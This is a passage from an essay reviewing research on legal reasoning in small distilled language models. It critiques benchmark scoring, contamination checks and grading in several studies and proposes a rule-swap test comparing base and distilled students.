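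The judge also fails a whole trace for a single error, so its score favours short traces and doesn't measure how often steps are wrong. If each step has a 10% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a trace of ten steps passes 35% of the time and a trace of four steps 66% of the time. LegalDrill trains students to write concisely, so their traces could pass more often even if each step were as likely to be wrong as before.

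This could explain a surprising result on private documents from the financial industry. On questions about powers of attorney, the share of the 0.6-billion-parameter student's traces that passed rose from 27% to 72%. Its teacher for this test, GPT-4o, reached only 67%, although it answered more questions correctly (91% against the student's 87%). The judge is also a fairly small model and may be no better at tax law than the models it grades.

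The choice of teacher mattered most on the privacy policies. The 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 85% with the Qwen teacher and only 60% with GPT-4o, which itself scored 67%.

### When written reasoning helps

How much written steps help small models depends on the legal task. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, Vaddi (2026) tested nine models on three benchmarks, using five prompting methods and three random samples of questions, for 405 runs in total. Seven of the models are open and small, although one, Qwen3-A3B, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. The other two are GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

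Vaddi didn't train any of the models or classify them as distilled or undistilled. For Nemotron-9B, the paper cites work on shrinking models through pruning and distillation, but that kind of distillation usually trains a small model to match a larger one's token probabilities on ordinary text rather than to copy its reasoning traces. The study is therefore about written reasoning in small models generally and can't show what reasoning distillation adds.

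In ContractNLI, the model decides whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In CaseHOLD, it reads an excerpt from a court opinion with one citation hidden and chooses which of five holdings (the legal points a court decided) belongs there. In the third test, it reads the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) and has to name exactly the articles that were violated. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

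| Prompt | ContractNLI | CaseHOLD | ECtHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 57.0 | 53.7 | 4.9 |
| Three worked examples first | 60.8 | 53.2 | 5.1 |
| Think step by step | 65.5 | 37.7 | 1.1 |

Most of the gain on ContractNLI came from Nemotron, which often gave unusable answers when asked to answer directly and gained 43.8 points from writing steps. In the one sample where Vaddi reports each model's result, the average gain was 7.4 points with Nemotron and 2.9 without it. Two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did worse when they wrote steps. The results therefore don't clearly show that reasoning helps with contracts but hinders choosing a holding.

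The losses on CaseHOLD may come largely from scoring. Vaddi limited the step-by-step responses to 512 tokens, so some may have been cut off before reaching an answer. When a response contained several valid labels, the program took the first one, so a model that began by explaining why option A was wrong could have had A recorded as its answer. Seven of the nine models lost between 8.8 and 37.2 points, but Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.2, and Vaddi suggests that this model followed the answer format better than the others. Allowing longer responses and scoring only a clearly marked final answer would show whether the reasoning itself lowered the scores.

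### A student that needed the statute in its prompt

In *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context*, Kamal, Zaman and colleagues (2026) built a legal assistant that runs offline on a phone. The teacher was the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, and the student was the 2-billion-parameter version. The teacher answered 9,429 questions about Bangladeshi statutes with the relevant passages in its prompt. It named a legal principle, applied it and stated a conclusion. The student learned from the text of these answers and from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 50 most likely tokens at each position.

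Kamal and colleagues then tested the student on 50 new questions, with and without retrieval, which searches a database of statutes and adds the best matches to the prompt. They compared each answer with the teacher's, which was written with retrieval. They used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of one text's wording appears in the same order in another.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
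|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | Not reported | 0.2323 |
| Student after distillation | 0.1120 | 0.4715 |

The distilled student scored lower without the statutes than the undistilled student did with them. Kamal and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches the structure of legal reasoning and that retrieval supplies the facts. That is plausible, since a student this small can't store a country's statutes. But the table has no score for the undistilled student without the statutes, so it can't show whether distillation helped or hurt a student working from memory.

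Length also lowers the score for the student without retrieval, whose answers averaged 411 tokens instead of 199. Suppose an answer shares 80 words, in order, with a 200-word reference. If the answer is also 200 words long, precision and recall are both 0.4, and so is ROUGE-L. If it is 400 words long, precision halves and ROUGE-L falls to about 0.27, even though the answer contains as much of the reference.

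The more serious problem is that ROUGE-L directly rewards surface imitation. Kamal and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned the student on reasoning text alone, and they concluded from its score of about 0.20 that ordinary fine-tuning can't transfer legal reasoning. But the teachers in those attempts were two 27-billion-parameter models, while the 9-billion-parameter model had written the reference answers. When the student began to learn from the 9-billion-parameter model, its score jumped to 0.39. A student could gain a lot on this measure just by picking up that model's phrasing.

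A practising lawyer rated all 50 answers from the distilled student with retrieval and gave 45 of them a 4 or 5 out of 5, which is some evidence of legal quality. The lawyer did not rate the undistilled student, so we don't know how much of that quality came from distillation.

### Reciting the law and using it

The legal students' scores mix two abilities, knowing the law and applying it. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested these separately in ten large general-purpose models, including R1. None was a small distilled student, and none had special legal training.

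The recall tasks used all 306 Chinese national statutes, including past versions, divided into 64,849 entries. In one task, the model was given a passage and the version of the law it came from, and had to identify the article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers. In the other, it was given the numbers and had to recite the text. Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best at identifying the article, with 58.8% accuracy. Average accuracy across all the models fell to about a third of its level when they also had to identify the paragraph. R1's citations were among the most accurate, but it still mixed clauses from different articles, quoted outdated versions and invented provisions.

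These results raise doubts about the traces used to train Unilaw-R1. DeepSeek-V3, which rewrote some of those traces to include accurate article numbers, found the right article in only 56.1% of cases. Well-known articles in exam questions may be easier to identify than the average entry in the corpus, but a trace with a precise citation could still easily cite the wrong law.

In the application test, the models analysed the central dispute in 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance for other courts. A language model compared each analysis with the court's reasoning and scored it out of 100. It also rated five qualities of each analysis from 0 to 20. The next table shows these ratings for four of the models.

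| Model | Overall (of 100) | Reasoning | Knowledge | Structure | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 54.9 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 71.5 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 19.9 |

The weaker models wrote well-organised analyses but did much worse on reasoning and knowledge, so a reader who judged them by structure would have overrated them. This pattern also occurs in large models not distilled from R1, so finding it in a student would not by itself show that distillation caused it.

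Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best at recalling articles, came seventh in case analysis. Across the ten models, scores for paragraph-level recall and case analysis correlated at 0.70, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that good reasoning requires both knowledge and general thinking ability. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

The case scores also have weaknesses. The two models that graded the answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro and R1, also scored highest, so they may have given higher scores to answers that resembled their own. Their scores correlated at 0.98 with each other, and the automatic scores correlated at 0.82 with those of three legal experts, who checked only 20 cases. The court's reasoning is also public, so a model may have been trained on it.

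### Comparing precedents in three stages

When the prompt supplies every rule, a model does not need to recall any. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, used such prompts to test whether models could argue that an earlier case does not control the present one, a common task in American law. They reduced trade secret cases to short lists of factors, each favouring the plaintiff or the defendant, and gave the models a diagram of the broader legal concerns that each factor supports. A program worked out the correct answers from the same rules.

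Suppose that the plaintiff in an earlier case won partly because it had locked up its designs, and that the plaintiff in the present case did not. The task has three stages:

1. The model identifies the distinctions, meaning the differences that make the earlier case a worse guide to the present one. The missing locks are a distinction.
2. It decides whether a given distinction can be emphasised or downplayed. If the present plaintiff made its employees sign secrecy agreements, its lawyer can downplay the missing locks, because the agreements also show an effort to protect the secret. If it did nothing else to protect its designs, the other side can emphasise them.
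3. It lists every significant distinction, which is one that can be emphasised and can't be downplayed.

The five reasoning models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all scored 100% on the first stage. They scored between 64.8% and 92.1% on the second, and between 11.5% and 34.0% on the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models handle surface comparison well but fail at integrated legal reasoning.

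Part of this drop comes from all-or-nothing scoring, because the third stage requires the complete list. The example problem in the paper has four distinctions to check. If a model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right with probability p⁴. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 78.7% on the second stage, which would predict about 38% on the third. It scored 34.0%, so accumulated errors explain nearly all of its decline. GPT-5 scored 92.1% on the second stage, which would predict 72% on the third, but it scored below 34%, so the third stage must also be difficult for it in some other way.

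The thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-235B provide better evidence that written reasoning matters. Without a reasoning trace, the model scored 30.0% on the second stage and 0% on the third. Guessing among the four pairs of yes-or-no answers on the second stage would score about 25%. The prompt contained all the rules, so the trace can't have helped just by reminding the model of the law. But the two versions were also trained differently, so the trace may not explain the whole gap.

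The models wrote more when they were wrong. On the second stage, GPT-5 used 4,456 tokens on average for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. As with the small students in Boizard and colleagues' study, harder problems could cause both the longer answers and the errors.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two models' reasoning traces for one problem. The Qwen model repeatedly restated the definitions but applied them correctly in the steps shown in the paper. The much shorter trace by gpt-oss-120b missed one supporting factor and wrongly labelled a distinction significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that slower, more methodical reasoning may be necessary for such problems, though this is only one pair of traces.

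All the models in this study were large, and none was a small student trained on a teacher's traces.

### Changing the rule while the facts stay the same

Invented cases limit what a model can remember, but most legal benchmarks use published material. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found that contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training text, can inflate scores in tax law. To check for contamination in CaseHOLD, *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) had a model replace all case names and citations with plausible invented ones and leave the facts alone. If scores fell, the tested model had probably relied on the names. But a model that remembered the wording of the opinion could still pass.

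Doyle and Tucker, in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, changed the rule instead. American states often disagree on a legal question, so a model's training text contains many examples of the majority rule and fewer of a minority rule. It contains no examples of a rule that the researchers made up. They wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts for each of three areas: damages, hearsay and noncompete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a competitor. They chose facts that have a clear outcome under each rule, and a different outcome when the rule changes.

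Here is an invented example of the design. A sales manager who knows her employer's secret prices agrees not to work for a competitor in the same city for six months after leaving. After three years with the company, she leaves and joins a rival across the street.

| Rule in the prompt | Right answer | Answer from memory of the usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: courts enforce the clause if it is reasonable and protects a legitimate interest | Enforceable | Enforceable |
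| Minority: courts do not enforce such clauses against employees | Unenforceable | Enforceable |
| Invented: courts enforce the clause only after seven years of employment | Unenforceable | Enforceable |

All three rules are easy to apply, so a model that reasons from the rule should do about equally well on each. Doyle and Tucker found that models did best with majority rules, worst with minority rules, and in between with invented ones. They conclude that scores on legal tasks may depend on how closely the task resembles the training data, and that common rules may interfere with a model's use of rare rules that contradict them.

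The advantage of the majority rule fits this conclusion well. The order of the other two is harder to explain, because invented rules are the least familiar and also contradict the majority rule. Perhaps a model associates a real minority rule with the majority rule because many texts discuss them together, but has no such associations for an invented rule. The minority rules may also have been more complicated to apply.

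Chance is another possibility. With 8 to 12 sets of facts in an area, one set changes the area's score by 8 to 12.5 points. Asking each question many times would measure the model's performance on those sets more precisely, but it wouldn't make the facts more representative of the area.

Doyle and Tucker focus on frontier models and do not compare a student model before and after distillation. The next table shows how little the research on distilled legal models overlaps with the tests of rule application.

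| Study | Small student trained on a teacher's reasoning? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (Unilaw-R1) | Yes | Answers |
| Hu and colleagues (Legal-R1) | Yes | Final outputs |
| Li and colleagues (LegalDrill) | Yes | Answers, and whether a trace contains any error |
| Kamal and colleagues | Yes | Similarity to the teacher's text, and one lawyer's ratings |
| Vaddi | None identified | Answers, with and without written steps |
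| Xu and colleagues | No | Recall of statutes and analysis of cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Answers at three stages |
| Doyle and Tucker | None identified | Answers under three kinds of rule |

None of these studies checks a student model's legal reasoning traces step by step before and after distillation, as Jiang and colleagues did in medicine. LegalDrill comes closest, but its judge gives one verdict on the whole trace.

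### How to run the rule swap on a student

The rule swap needs few changes to test what distillation adds. Researchers would give the same facts and rules to the base student and the distilled student and calculate a familiarity gap for each:

gap = accuracy with the majority rule − accuracy with the invented rule

They would then subtract the base student's gap from the distilled student's. Three invented sets of results show what this could reveal.

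| Student | Majority rule (%) | Invented rule (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base student | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Distilled student that learned to apply rules | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| Distilled student that learned common outcomes | 85 | 53 | 32 |

On an ordinary benchmark, which mostly contains familiar rules, the two distilled students would look equally good.

Training a third student on the same questions with answers only would show whether a change in the gap came from the traces or from more practice with legal questions. The invented rules should match the majority rule in length and number of conditions, or the gap would partly measure how complicated the rules are. Each set of facts also needs versions in which the majority rule gives "no" and the invented rule gives "yes", so that a student can't score well by always rejecting the usual outcome.

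The test would need many more sets of facts than Doyle and Tucker used. Suppose the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 40 points across sets of facts. With 10 sets, the margin of error for the average change would be about 25 points, too wide to detect most plausible effects. With 100 sets, it would be about 8 points.

The traces would show where a student goes wrong. In the noncompete example, a student might write that courts enforce reasonable restrictions, which replaces the rule in the prompt with the usual one. It might state the seven-year rule correctly but misapply it by concluding that three years is enough. Or it might apply the rule correctly in the trace and still give the opposite answer, which would suggest that the answer did not depend on the trace. A separate question about what the rule requires would help identify students that had misread it.

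Unilaw-R1 and the Chinese half of Legal-R1 would need a different source of rules, because China's national statutes don't vary from place to place as American state law does. Earlier versions of those statutes could serve instead, and the corpus that Xu and colleagues built includes them. A researcher could put an old version of an article in the prompt, state that it governs the case, and use facts for which the old and current versions give different results. Both versions are real law and often have similar wording, so they may be easier to match for difficulty than a majority rule and an invented one. If distillation mainly taught a student the outcomes in its training questions, it should raise the student's accuracy more under whichever version those questions used.
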